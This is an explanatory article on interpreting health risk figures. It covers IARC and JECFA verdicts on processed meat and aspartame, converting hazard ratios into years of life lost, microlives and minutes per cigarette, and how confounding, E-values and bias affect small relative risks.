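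Sandman points out that a large effect is easier to detect, so strong carcinogens tend to have better evidence behind them. But a substance with a small effect can also reach Group 1 if enough good studies find that effect.

### Bacon and cigarettes in October 2015

Processed meat was placed in Group 1 in October 2015, with 15 of the 22 experts voting for that classification, by Sandman's account. Four days before the announcement, the Daily Mail reported that bacon, burgers and sausages were "as big a cancer threat as cigarettes". On the day of the announcement, the Guardian placed processed meat "among most carcinogenic substances", alongside cigarettes, alcohol, asbestos and arsenic. Both papers treated substances with the same grade of evidence as if they were equally dangerous.

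Smoking adds far more absolute risk than processed meat does. Full Fact gives the chance of lung cancer in the UK as about 1 in 100 for lifelong non-smokers and more than 20 in 100 for people who smoke a pack a day. Smoking that much therefore adds at least 19 cases per 100 people, while a daily bacon sandwich adds about one. WHO cited estimates of 34,000 cancer deaths a year worldwide from diets high in processed meat and about a million from tobacco. Dana Loomis, an IARC researcher, told Euronews (2015) that the risk from tobacco was ten times larger, a figure that is, if anything, too low.

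Sandman, who advises organisations on how to talk about danger, argues that people ask two questions about a hazard: "How bad is it?" and "How sure are you?" IARC had answered the second, but he thinks it wrote its press release so that readers would believe it had answered the first. The release gave the 18% figure without a baseline or a comparison with smoking. IARC's clear statements that the groups don't measure danger were in separate documents, linked at the bottom.

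Sandman is right about the omissions, but they are weak evidence of intent. The release also quoted Kurt Straif, the head of IARC's classification programme, saying that the risk to an individual "remains small". The Daily Mail's headline came out before the release, so the release's wording can't have caused that mistake. Sandman also found more reporters who thought the announcement was misleading than reporters it had misled.

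### Two verdicts on aspartame

In July 2023, IARC published its classification of aspartame, a sweetener in diet drinks, chewing gum and yogurt, alongside an assessment of actual doses by the Joint FAO/WHO Expert Committee on Food Additives (JECFA). McConway couldn't recall IARC publishing the two together before. JECFA advises the World Health Organization and the UN's Food and Agriculture Organization on safe amounts of additives.

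IARC's 25 experts met in Lyon in June. IARC and JECFA's *Summary of findings of the evaluation of aspartame* (2023) describes what they weighed:

- **People.** Three studies, covering four large cohorts, had looked at liver cancer and artificially sweetened drinks, which served as a stand-in for aspartame. All three found more liver cancer among drinkers, either overall or in important subgroups. The experts couldn't rule out chance, bias or confounding, so they called the evidence limited.
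- **Animals.** Three published studies reported more tumours in mice and rats. In two of them, the researchers had dosed animals from before birth without allowing for the fact that littermates share genes and so may respond alike. The experts also doubted some of the diagnoses, and again they settled on "limited".
- **Mechanism.** Aspartame caused oxidative stress, a form of chemical damage to cells, in laboratory systems. Evidence for other routes to cancer was weaker, and this too was limited.

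Under IARC's rules, limited evidence in humans is enough on its own for Group 2B. A minority of the experts thought the animal evidence was sufficient, which would have moved aspartame up to Group 2A.

JECFA met two weeks later, and three of its members had sat in on the IARC meeting as observers. It reviewed largely the same research and found the link between aspartame and cancer in people "not convincing". JECFA's *Summary and conclusions* (2023) gives two main reasons for doubting that aspartame could cause cancer. First, aspartame breaks down completely in the gut, so none reaches the bloodstream, and people also get the breakdown products (phenylalanine, aspartic acid and methanol) from ordinary food. Second, the animal studies with positive results had let most of the animals live until they died naturally, and because cancer becomes more common with age, the extra tumours were hard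 to interpret. JECFA therefore left its *acceptable daily intake* unchanged at 40 mg per kg of body weight.

### How an acceptable daily intake is made

An acceptable daily intake (ADI) is an estimate of how much of a substance a person can consume every day over a lifetime without appreciable risk. JECFA set the ADI for aspartame in 1981 from a study in which rats ate the sweetener for 104 weeks.

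1. Find the highest dose that caused no harm in the animals. Here it was 4,000 mg per kg a day.
2. Divide by a safety factor, usually 100. By convention, this is 10 because people may be more sensitive than rats, times 10 because some people are more sensitive than others. The result is 40 mg per kg.
3. Multiply by body weight. A 70 kg adult can have 2,800 mg a day.

A can of diet drink contains 200 to 300 mg of aspartame. According to IARC and JECFA's joint press release, *Aspartame hazard and risk assessment results released*, a 70 kg adult would need to drink more than 9 to 14 cans a day to exceed the daily limit of 40 mg per kg of body weight, assuming no aspartame from other foods. For a 20 kg child, the same calculation gives about 3 to 4 cans. JECFA estimated that adults with high intakes get 12 mg per kg a day and children with high intakes get 20, which is half the limit.

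The limit does not mark the dose at which harm begins. The rat study doesn't show what that dose is, because the researchers tried nothing higher than 4,000 mg per kg, which for a 70 kg person would be more than 900 cans a day. American regulators use an ADI of 50 mg per kg for the same sweetener. McConway interprets the ADI as a level that consumption should *generally* stay below over a lifetime, so one day above it is not a reason to worry.

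An ADI is also based on the assumption that harm is negligible below some dose, as in the threshold curve above. Toxicologists usually make that assumption only for substances that don't damage DNA, which is why it mattered that JECFA had no concern about such damage from aspartame.

The human studies are harder to reconcile with the limit. In the French sweetener cohort, higher consumers of aspartame averaged 47 mg a day, or about 0.7 mg per kg for a 70 kg adult, and they had more disease than non-consumers. If aspartame caused that difference, the limit of 40 mg per kg a day would be far too high. JECFA kept the limit because it didn't think the evidence showed that aspartame was the cause.

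Readers can't convert either verdict into cases per thousand people. Group 2B is a rating of the evidence that something causes cancer, and the ADI is a limit on daily intake that comes with no estimate of how much disease occurs below or above it.

### Does a hazard label on its own mislead?

Someone leaked IARC's classification about two weeks before the joint release, so the public heard "possibly" before it heard about the dose. Gunter Kuhnle, a nutrition scientist, told the Science Media Centre that the leak might have caused needless worry. Spiegelhalter called the IARC reports "a bit farcical", since "possibly carcinogenic" got a lot of media attention while the committee that studies the size of any risk found no convincing evidence of harm. Critics like him object that most people take a carcinogen label as a warning about what they eat, though the label doesn't show whether the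 danger is large or negligible.

IARC says that hazard identification is the "first fundamental step", and that other bodies then estimate risk and decide what to do. It names hazards even when risks look low because exposure may be widespread, nobody has measured it in many populations, and new uses can raise it later.

This is a good argument for hazard identification, but it doesn't justify announcing the result without indicating the size of the risk. Waiting for a risk assessment isn't always possible, because, as McConway notes, no international body exists to do one for many, perhaps most, of the agents IARC classifies. In those cases IARC could still state the baseline risk and the likely increase whenever its sources contain them, as they did for processed meat.

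The two aspartame verdicts are consistent. JECFA found no convincing evidence of harm at the amounts people consume, and IARC left open whether aspartame can cause cancer in any circumstances.

Neither position has changed much since 2023. IARC published its full report in September 2024 and kept aspartame in Group 2B, according to AIHA's *IARC Publishes Monographs on Aspartame, Two Flavoring Substances* (2024). In September 2026 the European Food Safety Authority (EFSA) finished reviewing a related additive, a salt of aspartame and the sweetener acesulfame K. The review also covered the aspartame research published since 2013 and confirmed the 40 mg per kg limit, as Gavilán and Muniesa report in *La EFSA confirma la seguridad del aspartamo*. EFSA (2026) estimated that current intakes were below the limits in every age group. Several campaign groups strongly contested the conclusion, according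 to Executive Digest's *Aspartame não apresenta riscos para a saúde segundo agência da UE* (2026).

EFSA has raised the daily limit for acesulfame K from 9 to 15 mg per kg. According to Food Business MEA's *EFSA reaffirms safety of Acesulfame K, raises Acceptable Daily Intake*, the new limit is based on a two-year study in which rats showed no harm at 1,500 mg per kg, the highest dose tested. The limit is one hundredth of that dose.

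## How is a higher death rate turned into lost life?

When researchers report that a habit raises the "risk of death" by some percentage, they mean the death rate, the chance that someone of a given age dies within the year. Everyone dies eventually, so a higher death rate means dying sooner, and a reader has to convert the increase into years of life lost to see how large the effect is.

In 2012 researchers at Harvard linked each extra daily portion of unprocessed red meat to a 13% higher death rate (hazard ratio 1.13, 95% confidence interval 1.07 to 1.20), according to the abstract quoted in Faunalytics' *Red Meat Consumption And Mortality*. A portion was 85 g, about the size of a pack of cards. The researchers followed 37,698 men for up to 22 years and 83,644 women for up to 28 years, according to Harvard Gazette's *Red meat raises red flags* (2012). None had cardiovascular disease or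 cancer at the start, and all answered a diet questionnaire every four years. During the study, 23,926 of them died.

The Daily Express told its readers that 10% of all deaths could be avoided if people ate less than half a portion of meat a day. Some people thought that meat eaters would live 13% less. *Meat Your Doom* (2015), a Slate Star Codex post by a psychiatrist, explains the same mistake using a 20% increase in the death rate. That increase shortens a life of 80 years to about 78, not to the 64 you get by taking off 20%.

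### Two friends aged 40

Spiegelhalter (2012), in *Understanding uncertainty*, explained the Harvard result with two imaginary friends, Mike and Sam. Both are 40, with the same weight, drinking habits, exercise and family history. Mike eats a quarter-pound (113 g) burger for lunch from Monday to Friday. Sam eats the same diet, except that he has no meat at those lunches. Mike's burgers average 81 g a day over the week, which is close enough to the daily portion that the hazard ratio is for. Spiegelhalter treats Sam as an average man.

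The calculation needs a *life table*, which gives the chance of dying at each age. Spiegelhalter used the official table for men in England and Wales in 2008–2010. The steps are:

1. Look up Sam's chance of dying before his next birthday, at every age from 40 upwards. At 40 it is 0.162%.
2. Multiply each of these chances by 1.13 to get Mike's. At 40, his is 0.183%.
3. Start with a large group of 40-year-olds. Take away those who die at 40, apply the chance for age 41 to the rest, and carry on until nobody is left.
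4. Average the ages at death. Add half a year, since people die throughout the year and not on their birthdays.

Sam can expect another 40 years and Mike another 39, so on average Sam lives to 80 and Mike to 79. Before rounding, they can expect another 39.8 and 38.6 years, so Mike loses an average of 1.2 years.

The table below shows step 3 for 1,000 men like each friend. It replaces the official figures with a smooth curve, in which the death rate starts at 0.162% a year at age 40 and rises by 9.2% with each year of age. This curve gives Sam the same life expectancy as the official table.

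| Age | Men like Sam still alive | Men like Mike still alive | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50 | 974 | 971 | 3 |
| 60 | 915 | 905 | 10 |
| 70 | 787 | 763 | 24 |
| 80 | 547 | 506 | 41 |
| 90 | 227 | 188 | 39 |
| 100 | 27 | 17 | 10 |

The gaps add up to 127. Each unit of that total stands for about ten years of life, so 1,000 men like Mike lose about 1,270 years between them, or about 1.3 years each.

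The gap is tiny at first because very few men die in their forties, so a 13% higher death rate adds few deaths. At 40, the burgers add about 2 deaths a year per 10,000 men. At 80, they add about 70, but men who die at that age lose few years of life.

Anyone can repeat this calculation in a spreadsheet using a national life table. The Office for National Statistics' *National life tables* now cover 2022 to 2024, and most rich countries publish similar tables.

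### Why the loss is about a year

Because death rates climb steeply with age, a 13% higher rate takes only about a quarter as many years from Sam as it would if death rates were the same at every age. With constant rates, remaining life expectancy would be one divided by the death rate, and a 13% higher rate would cut his 40 years to 35.4. The people who took 13% off would then have been roughly right, at least about the years he has left.

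In 1825, Benjamin Gompertz described how the risk of death rises exponentially with age. In England and Wales, the chance of dying within a year rises by about 10% with each year of age between 30 and 95, so it doubles roughly every seven years. A 13% increase in that chance therefore equals the rise from a little over a year of ageing.

In symbols, the death rate at age x is

m(x) = A × e^(βx),

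where A is a constant and β is the yearly slope of the logarithm of the death rate. A rise of 10% a year means that β is ln(1.1), or 0.095. Multiplying the rate by a hazard ratio gives

HR × A × e^(βx) = A × e^(β(x + ln(HR)/β)).

The right-hand side is the death rate of an unexposed person who is ln(HR)/β years older. An exposed person is in effect that much further along the curve at every age, so

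**years lost ≈ ln(HR) / β.**

For 1.13 this is 0.122 ÷ 0.095, or 1.3 years.

The formula slightly overstates the loss, and the error grows with age. Hardly anyone dies at 30, so a 30-year-old's expected age at death barely changes by the next birthday. More people die at 70, so those who reach 71 have a later expected age at death than the whole group had at 70. Being a year further along the curve at 70 therefore shortens life expectancy by less than a year.

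Væth, Skriver and Støvring (2018), in *The impact of proportional changes in age-specific mortality on life expectancy*, proved how large this correction is when death rates follow Gompertz's law exactly. Real death rates are higher in childhood than the law predicts and flatten at very old ages, so the researchers also checked the result against life tables for Swedish women. For 2010–2014, the years lost were close to 8.4 × ln(HR) for a woman aged 30 and 6.4 × ln(HR) for a woman aged 70. By this rule, a doubled death rate shortens a 30-year-old woman's life expectancy by 5.8 years, compared with 5.9 in the full life table. The rule is less accurate at 70, where it gives 4.4 years and the life table gives 4.2, but it is still good enough for judging a news story.

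The multiplier depends on the population. For Swedish women in 1910–1914 it was 11.9 at age 30, because far more women died young and the death rate rose less steeply with age. For them, doubling the death rate meant 8.4 years of lost life. In a country with high death rates among young adults, a local life table is a better guide than the shortcut.

### Effective age and microlives

The shift along the curve is useful in its own right. In 2016 Spiegelhalter, in *How old are you, really*, called it a change in *effective age*, meaning the age of a typical healthy person with the same risk. He rounded β to 0.1, which gives

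**years added to effective age ≈ 10 × ln(HR).**

Someone who smokes 20 cigarettes a day has a hazard ratio of about 2.2, which adds 8 years to their effective age. A 50-year-old who smokes that much has about the same chance of dying this year as a 58-year-old who doesn't smoke. Watching two hours of television a day (hazard ratio 1.08) goes with an extra year of effective age, and doing some exercise instead of none (0.82) takes off two years.

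The number of years is the same at any age if the exposure multiplies the death rate by the same factor throughout life and a healthy person's death rate rises by a fixed percentage each year.

The choice of "healthy person" matters too. A website called Ubble compared its users with the average five-year death risk of the population. Most of that risk comes from a minority who are already ill, so almost everyone came out younger than they were, often by about ten years. (Spiegelhalter suggests comparing people with a healthy population, or with the median risk.)

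A loss of one year out of 40 is easy to dismiss because it comes at the end of life, so Spiegelhalter also spread it over the remaining years. One year in 40 is about a week a year, or half an hour a day. *Using speed of ageing and “microlives” to communicate the effects* (Spiegelhalter, 2012) calls half an hour of life expectancy a *microlife*, because a million half-hours is 57 years, roughly an adult lifetime. The match is loose, since a 35-year-old man could expect to live 45 more years at the death rates of the time, which is under 800,000 half-hours.

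Spiegelhalter converted a range of hazard ratios with life tables for England and Wales, starting at age 35, and fitted a straight line to the results:

- microlives lost per day, men: 10.9 × ln(HR)
- microlives lost per day, women: 9.3 × ln(HR)

A simpler rule is that each 10% increase in the death rate means losing about one microlife, or half an hour of life expectancy, a day. In the BBC's *Red meat*, Spiegelhalter compared the half-hour lost to Mike's burger with smoking two cigarettes or being 5 kg overweight.

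Because the formulas use logarithms, multiplying hazard ratios is the same as adding microlives or years of effective age. Adding up the effects of several habits is correct only if the effects are independent, and ratios from separate studies may partly measure the same thing. Adding worked well in one case, the British cohort study EPIC-Norfolk. Its separate ratios for smoking, alcohol, inactivity and a poor diet multiply to 3.99, and people with all four habits had 4.04 times the death rate of people with none.

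### Four answers for the same 1.13

The shortcuts give slightly different answers for the Harvard result. Effective age goes up by 1.2 years. Gompertz's law with a 10% yearly rise in the death rate gives a loss of 1.3 years, and the multiplier for Swedish women aged 30 gives a loss of 1.0. The microlife formulas give a loss of 1.3 microlives a day for men and 1.1 for women, or about 40 and 34 minutes.

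Some of this difference comes from rounding, since ln(1.1) is 0.095, not 0.1. The rise in a person's effective age is also slightly more than the life they lose. In the Swedish table, women's death rates rose by about 12% with each year of age, so a 13% increase amounts to less ageing than it would if they rose by 10%. Microlives are counted per day, so the number also depends on how many days the loss is spread over.

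These differences come to a few months. The study's uncertainty is larger, since its confidence interval of 1.07 to 1.20 corresponds to 0.7 to 1.8 years of effective age.

### Which friend dies first?

The average loss of a year says little about how two particular lives will compare. Suppose that one of the friends dies on a certain day. Mike's chance of dying that day was 1.13 times Sam's, so the odds that it was Mike are 1.13 to 1. The same is true of every other day, as long as the ratio stays constant, and so it doesn't matter when the first death happens. Converting the odds to a probability gives

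**chance that the exposed person dies first = HR / (1 + HR).**

Mike's chance of dying before an otherwise identical friend who doesn't eat the burgers is 1.13 ÷ 2.13, or 53%, compared with 50% if he didn't eat them either. Spiegelhalter commented that this is not a big effect. Even someone with twice the death rate of their friend has a one in three chance of outliving them.

The table below compares the conversions. The last two rows omit the microlife formulas because they are accurate only for hazard ratios between 0.75 and 1.3.

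| Hazard ratio | Years added to effective age | Years lost, Swedish woman aged 30 | Microlives lost a day from age 35 (man / woman) | Chance of dying first |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1.05 | 0.5 | 0.4 | 0.5 / 0.5 | 51% |
| 1.10 | 1.0 | 0.8 | 1.0 / 0.9 | 52% |
| 1.13 | 1.2 | 1.0 | 1.3 / 1.1 | 53% |
| 1.20 | 1.8 | 1.5 | 2.0 / 1.7 | 55% |
| 1.30 | 2.6 | 2.2 | 2.9 / 2.4 | 57% |
| 1.50 | 4.1 | 3.4 | – | 60% |
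| 2.00 | 6.9 | 5.8 | – | 67% |

The hazard ratio in this table has to be for death from all causes. A ratio of 1.18 for bowel cancer can't be used. Bowel cancer causes only a small share of deaths, so the loss of life is far smaller than with the same ratio for all deaths.

### What the lost year takes for granted

All of these figures assume that the exposure causes the whole difference in death rates and that the hazard ratio stays the same until death. The Harvard team followed people for 28 years at most, while Spiegelhalter applied the ratio of 1.13 from age 40 to the end of life. If Mike's ratio fell to 1 at age 70, the loss calculated from the smooth curve above would halve to about 0.6 years. The starting age matters less. Starting at 25 lowers the number of microlives by about 20%, and starting at 45 raises it by about as much.

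The loss is also an average. All burger eaters might die a year early, or one in ten might die ten years early while the rest lose nothing. A cohort study can't easily tell these apart, because nobody can observe how long Mike would have lived without the burgers. Spiegelhalter lists this among the limits of microlives, which ignore differences in how people respond to the same exposure. The expected loss is the same either way for someone deciding what to have for lunch, but the difference would matter a lot to someone who could take a test to find out whether they were in the tenth who die early.

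Life expectancy counts a year in a nursing home the same as a year at 45, and it ignores illness that doesn't kill. But the quality of the years sometimes matters more than their number. The novelist Kingsley Amis joked that no pleasure was worth giving up for two more years in a geriatric home. The psychiatrist behind Slate Star Codex describes a severely ill patient who refused a drug because she had read that it raised mortality. He calculated that the drug would take a couple of months off her life, and asked whether she would rather have 80 years of severe illness or 79.5 years of feeling mostly fine. She eventually took it. Spiegelhalter suggests that a "healthy microlife" could count only time in good health, but he didn't have the data to calculate one.

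The result also depends on the life table. The 40 years for Sam come from a *period* table, which applies the death rates of one year (or a few years) to the rest of his life. A *cohort* table includes the improvements that statisticians expect as he gets older, and gives him 46 years. The Office for National Statistics considers cohort figures more suitable for estimating how long a person will live, but they depend on projections, so most comparisons between groups use period tables. The gap is large for young people. For a British man aged 26 in 2026, the Office for National Statistics gives a life expectancy of another 54.3 years from the period table and 59.2 from the cohort table.

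The loss from a hazard ratio changes much less. The Office projects that death rates at most ages will eventually fall by 1.1% a year. A person's own death rate would then rise by about 9% a year instead of 10%, and the loss for a hazard ratio of 1.13 would rise from about 1.3 to 1.5 years. Since that loss is spread over 46 years instead of 40, the minutes lost per day would stay almost the same.

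The half-hour per burger comes from dividing up the effect of a lifelong habit, as with the bacon sandwiches, so it doesn't show the effect of eating a single burger. Spiegelhalter gives the same warning about cigarettes and says nobody knows what damage a few of them do.

### Minutes per cigarette

The assumptions can change a per-serving figure substantially, as they do for cigarettes. Researchers agree that smoking shortens life and have followed smokers for decades, yet their estimates of the life lost per cigarette range from 11 to 22 minutes.

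The lowest estimate, 11 minutes of life lost per cigarette, comes from Shaw, Mitchell and Dorling (2000), in *Time for a smoke*, a letter to the BMJ. They took death rates from a 40-year study of 34,000 male British doctors, in which smokers had three times the death rate of non-smokers at ages 45 to 64 and twice the rate at 65 to 84. They applied these to the life table for men in England and Wales, which gave a loss of 6.5 years. They assumed that a man smokes 5,772 cigarettes a year from 17 until he dies at 71, or 311,688 cigarettes in total, and divided the 6.5 years by that number.

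Spiegelhalter's microlives paper estimated that each cigarette takes 15 minutes off a smoker's life. It used a hazard ratio of 2.17 for people who smoke 15 to 24 a day, which corresponds to a loss of 7.7 years of life expectancy for a 35-year-old man. Spread over his remaining 37 or so years, that loss is about five hours a day, or 15 minutes for each of 20 cigarettes. This counts only the cigarettes smoked after 35. Including 20 a day from age 17 to 35 would lower the figure to about 10 minutes.

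Sarah Jackson and colleagues at University College London (UCL) published the newest estimate in the journal *Addiction* at the end of 2024. Duboust (2025), in *Smoking a single cigarette can decrease your life expectancy by 20 minutes*, gives their figures as 17 minutes of life lost per cigarette for men and 22 for women. In the last three rows of the table, the numbers of cigarettes are calculated from the years and minutes.

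| Estimate | Years of life lost | Cigarettes counted | Minutes per cigarette |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2000, men | 6.5 | 311,688 | 11 |
| 2012, men | 7.7 | about 270,000 | 15 |
| 2024, men | 10 | about 309,000 | 17 |
| 2024, women | 11 | about 263,000 | 22 |

The 2000 and 2024 estimates for men use almost the same number of cigarettes, so nearly all of the rise from 11 to 17 minutes per cigarette comes from the increase in estimated loss of life from 6.5 years to 10. Lion Shahab, a UCL professor who wasn't part of the study, told Duboust that the earlier figure relied on incomplete data because the study of British doctors was still running. That study published its 50-year results in 2004. The doctors were born in the first decades of the twentieth century, and Cancer Research UK's *50 year tobacco study shows smokers lose a decade of life* (2004) describes British men of that generation as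 the first in the world in whom researchers could measure the full hazards of long-term smoking. The women's figure is higher partly because they lose an extra year, but mostly because the loss is divided among fewer cigarettes.

The men's figure went up by about 55%. Some of the coverage said it had nearly doubled, but that compared the 11 minutes, which was for men only, with a new average of 20 for men and women together.

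In the 2004 results, men who stopped smoking at 60, 50, 40 or 30 gained about 3, 6, 9 or 10 years of life compared with men who carried on. Continuing from 30 to 40 therefore shortens life by about one year, and continuing from 40 to 50 by about three. At the constant 5,772 cigarettes a year that Shaw and colleagues assumed, the life lost per cigarette is about three times as great in a man's forties as in his thirties.

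| Age at which the man smokes | Years of life lost | Minutes per cigarette |
|---|---|---|
| 17 to 30 | about 0 | about 0 |
| 30 to 40 | 1 | 9 |
| 40 to 50 | 3 | 27 |
| 50 to 60 | 3 | 27 |
| 60 to 71 | 3 | 25 |

These figures are rough, since the gains are rounded to whole years. The top row also applies only to men who then stop, because early smoking may well add to the damage in those who carry on. Still, the pattern fits Shahab's comment to Duboust that a cigarette after 45 probably shortens life much more than one at 20. It also fits Jackson's remark in CTV News' *A single cigarette slashes 20 minutes off your life expectancy* that people who quit by their early thirties tend to live about as long as people who never smoked. Jackson added that smoking seems to take away fairly healthy years from the middle of life, not the frail ones at the end.

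The UK health department had commissioned the UCL research. The government's *Quit for a week and save a day, say health experts* (2024) said that people who smoked ten cigarettes a day could save a whole day of life by 8 January if they quit on 1 January. That is 70 cigarettes at 20 minutes each, or about 23 hours. On the rough figures in the last table, the same week would save a man in his thirties about 11 hours and a man in his forties about 32 hours.

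## Can a small increase be trusted to be real?

The conversions so far, from extra cases to minutes per cigarette, assume that the exposure causes the whole difference between the groups. This is well established for cigarettes. For most foods it is uncertain, and that uncertainty matters more than anything in the arithmetic, because people choose what they eat, and those who choose differently also differ in income, sleep, exercise and much else.

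*Confounding* occurs when exposed and unexposed people differ in some way, other than the exposure, that produces or hides an association. Adjusting for these differences helps only to the extent that researchers have measured them well.

### How much can a hidden difference explain?

Suppose that a food has no effect on a disease, but some unmeasured factor multiplies the risk by c. A share p₁ of the people who eat the food have the factor, and so do a share p₀ of the people who don't. The study will then show a relative risk of

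(1 + p₁(c − 1)) / (1 + p₀(c − 1)).

| Factor multiplies the risk by | 40% of eaters and 25% of others have it | 60% of eaters and 20% of others have it |
|---|---|---|
| 1.5 | 1.07 | 1.18 |
| 2 | 1.12 | 1.33 |
| 3 | 1.20 | 1.57 |
| 10 | 1.42 | 2.29 |
| 100 | 1.58 | 2.90 |

Ordinary differences between exposed and unexposed people produce a relative risk of 1.1 to 1.3 for a harmless food. However dangerous the factor is, the relative risk in the middle column can't exceed 1.6, which is 40 divided by 25. To produce a false relative risk of 10, a factor must be at least ten times as common in exposed people and must also multiply the risk by at least ten, so it would be hard to overlook.

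The statistician Ronald Fisher suggested that the same genes might incline people to smoke and give them lung cancer. In 1959, Jerome Cornfield and colleagues replied that smokers had about nine times the risk of non-smokers. To explain that difference, the genes would have to be at least nine times as common among smokers, and nobody has found any such genes.

In a 1965 lecture, Austin Bradford Hill, who had run the early British studies of smoking with Richard Doll, listed nine things to consider when deciding whether an association is causal. He put the strength of the association first. He noted that smokers died of lung cancer at nine to ten times the rate of non-smokers, but of coronary thrombosis at no more than twice the rate. He found it much easier to imagine that something else in smokers' lives, such as diet or lack of exercise, was the real cause of the coronary deaths.

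He also warned against dismissing a cause just because the association is slight. Meningococcus causes meningitis, for example, even though few people who carry the bacterium get the disease. His own example supports the warning, since smoking does cause heart disease. Smoking's relative risk for lung cancer is so large partly because non-smokers rarely get lung cancer, whereas heart disease is common in everyone. A small relative risk therefore doesn't settle whether an exposure causes a disease, though a large one is good evidence that it does.

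### The E-value

In 2017 the biostatisticians Tyler VanderWeele and Peng Ding turned this reasoning into a single number, the *E-value*. It is the smallest E for which one unmeasured confounder could explain the whole relative risk, if that confounder were E times as common in exposed people and also multiplied the risk of the disease by E.

A confounder that is a times as common in exposed people and multiplies the risk by b can produce a relative risk of at most ab / (a + b − 1). Setting a and b both equal to E gives E² / (2E − 1) = RR, and solving for E gives

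**E = RR + √(RR × (RR − 1)).**

For the Harvard meat result of 1.13, the square root of 1.13 × 0.13 is 0.38, and adding that to 1.13 gives an E-value of 1.51. The same calculation for the processed meat figure of 1.18 gives 1.64.

| Relative risk | E-value |
|---|---|
| 1.05 | 1.28 |
| 1.13 | 1.51 |
| 1.18 | 1.64 |
| 2 | 3.41 |
| 10 | 19.5 |
| 20 | 39.5 |

The two links needn't be equally strong. An unmeasured factor as dangerous as smoking 20 cigarettes a day (a hazard ratio of about 2.2) could explain the whole 1.13 if it were only 1.3 times as common among meat eaters. An E-value can also be calculated for the end of the confidence interval nearest to 1. In the Harvard study that end is 1.07, which gives an E-value of 1.34, so an even weaker confounder could make the result compatible with no effect.

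In 2019, the epidemiologist John Ioannidis, with Yuan Jin Tan and Manuel Blum, objected to the E-value, mainly because it is calculated from the relative risk alone and so adds no information. Every relative risk of 1.13 has an E-value of 1.51, whether the researchers measured confounders carefully or hardly at all. There is also no agreed threshold for a reassuring E-value, so researchers can present almost any value as reassuring. VanderWeele, Ding and Maya Mathur replied that readers should not interpret the number alone, but use it to ask whether a confounder that strong could plausibly remain after adjustment.

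Both sides are right, and the E-value is helpful mostly as a reason to look for possible confounders. An E-value of 1.5 should prompt a search for those that are 1.5 times as common among exposed people as among unexposed people. Food studies usually have several.

### Four other ways to get a false result

Most large cohort studies of diet rely on questionnaires about what people usually eat. In 2003, Amy Subar and colleagues at the US National Cancer Institute checked such answers in 484 adults. The participants drank water containing rare isotopes, which let the team calculate how much energy their bodies burned. The energy intake men reported on the questionnaires was 31% to 36% lower than the energy they burned, and for women it was 34% to 38% lower.

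In **reverse causation**, the disease changes the habit. Inactive people seem more likely to develop dementia, but Séverine Sabia and colleagues (2017) found no such link when they followed about 10,000 British civil servants for 28 years. Those who later developed dementia began exercising less up to nine years before the diagnosis. In a shorter study, researchers could easily mistake that drop in exercise for a cause.

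A result can depend on which factors researchers adjust for, and there is rarely one right list. Chirag Patel and colleagues (2015) related each of 417 characteristics from an American health survey to the death rate, using all 8,192 possible combinations of 13 adjustments. For 31% of the characteristics, some combinations showed a higher death rate and others a lower one.

**Selective publication.** Philippa Easterbrook and colleagues (1991) traced 487 projects that an Oxford ethics committee had approved in the 1980s. Among the projects with finished analyses, those with statistically significant results had more than twice the odds of publication. The gap was larger for observational and laboratory studies, and the team found none for randomised trials.

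Small increases are the most vulnerable to all of this, since any of these errors can be as large as the increase itself.

### Is everything in the kitchen linked to cancer?

In 2013 Jonathan Schoenfeld and Ioannidis picked 50 common ingredients from random recipes in a cookbook and found studies of cancer risk for 40 of them. The original researchers had concluded in 191 of 264 results from single studies that the ingredient raised or lowered the risk, but three-quarters of the estimates had weak statistical support or none.

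The typical study that reported harm gave a relative risk of 2.2, and the typical study that reported protection gave 0.52. The typical meta-analysis, which pools studies, gave 0.96. A small study can reach statistical significance only if its estimate is large, so significant results from small studies tend to be exaggerated. A large relative risk from one food study is therefore much less convincing than Hill's strength criterion suggests.

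In 2018 Ioannidis argued that the associations in cohort studies would imply unbelievable effects on lifespan if they were causal and lasted a lifetime. He wrote that twelve hazelnuts a day would then add 12 years of life, a daily mandarin would add 5, and two slices of bacon a day would take off 10.

His figures look several times too large, though. By the Gompertz rule, ln(HR) ÷ 0.095, gaining 12 years would require a 68% lower death rate. Pooled cohort studies link a daily handful of nuts to a death rate a fifth to a quarter lower, or about 2 to 3 years of life. The objection remains, because that is still a lot for a handful of nuts, and half a dozen such foods would add up to more than a decade, about what a lifelong smoker loses.

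Nutritional epidemiologists reply that the effects of different foods don't simply add up, because someone who eats more nuts eats less of something else, and the same people tend to eat all the healthy foods. In a 2015 defense of the field, Ambika Satija, Walter Willett, Frank Hu and a colleague argued that it should not be judged on single studies. Nobody can assign thousands of people a diet for thirty years, so researchers have to combine cohort studies with short trials and laboratory work.

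Cohort studies linked trans fats, which manufacturers make by partly hardening vegetable oils, to heart disease, and short trials showed that these fats worsen cholesterol levels. O'Neill (2026), in *Ultra-processed foods and cardiometabolic risk*, counts them among the best-supported dietary causes of cardiovascular disease and lists bans in the EU, the US, the UK and Canada.

### Small effects that are probably real

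Some relative risks that scientists accept as causal are no bigger than those for foods. In 1997 Allan Hackshaw, Malcolm Law and Nicholas Wald pooled 37 studies and found 24% more lung cancer in non-smokers who lived with a smoker than in those who didn't. They then estimated each source of bias separately. The figure was inflated because some supposed non-smokers had smoked and because people who live with smokers tend to have worse diets. It was also lowered because the comparison group had breathed some smoke. The corrections nearly cancelled out, leaving an excess of 26%.

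Researchers studying passive smoking also had a check that food researchers usually lack. Judging by the traces of nicotine in their bodies, non-smokers who live with smokers take in around 1% of a smoker's dose. Scaling smokers' risk down to that dose predicts a 19% increase in risk, close to what the studies found.

For air pollution the ratio is smaller still. In a review for the World Health Organization, Jie Chen and Gerard Hoek (2020) found that the death rate rose 8% for each extra 10 micrograms of fine particles per cubic metre of air. People have less choice over the air they breathe than over what they eat, and their exposure sometimes changes for reasons unrelated to their health or habits. A strike closed a steel mill in Utah Valley for about a year from 1986. Arden Pope found that children's hospital admissions for lung conditions were two to three times as high in the winters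 when the mill was running as when it was closed.

Errors in measuring the exposure can also make a risk look smaller than it is. Random errors mix up light and heavy consumers, which makes the groups look more alike and pulls the relative risk towards 1. Stephen MacMahon and colleagues (1990) found that a single blood pressure reading is such a poor guide to a person's usual pressure that correcting for it strengthened the links with stroke and heart disease by about 60%. A questionnaire that captured only 40% of the true differences in intake, on the logarithmic scale, would reduce a real relative risk of 1.5 to an observed 1.18.

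The argument that measurement error hides a larger effect holds only for random errors in the exposure itself. If heavier people underreport what they eat by more than others do, the error can raise or lower the estimated risk. Random error in measuring a confounder makes the adjustment incomplete, and the confounding that remains can exaggerate the risk.

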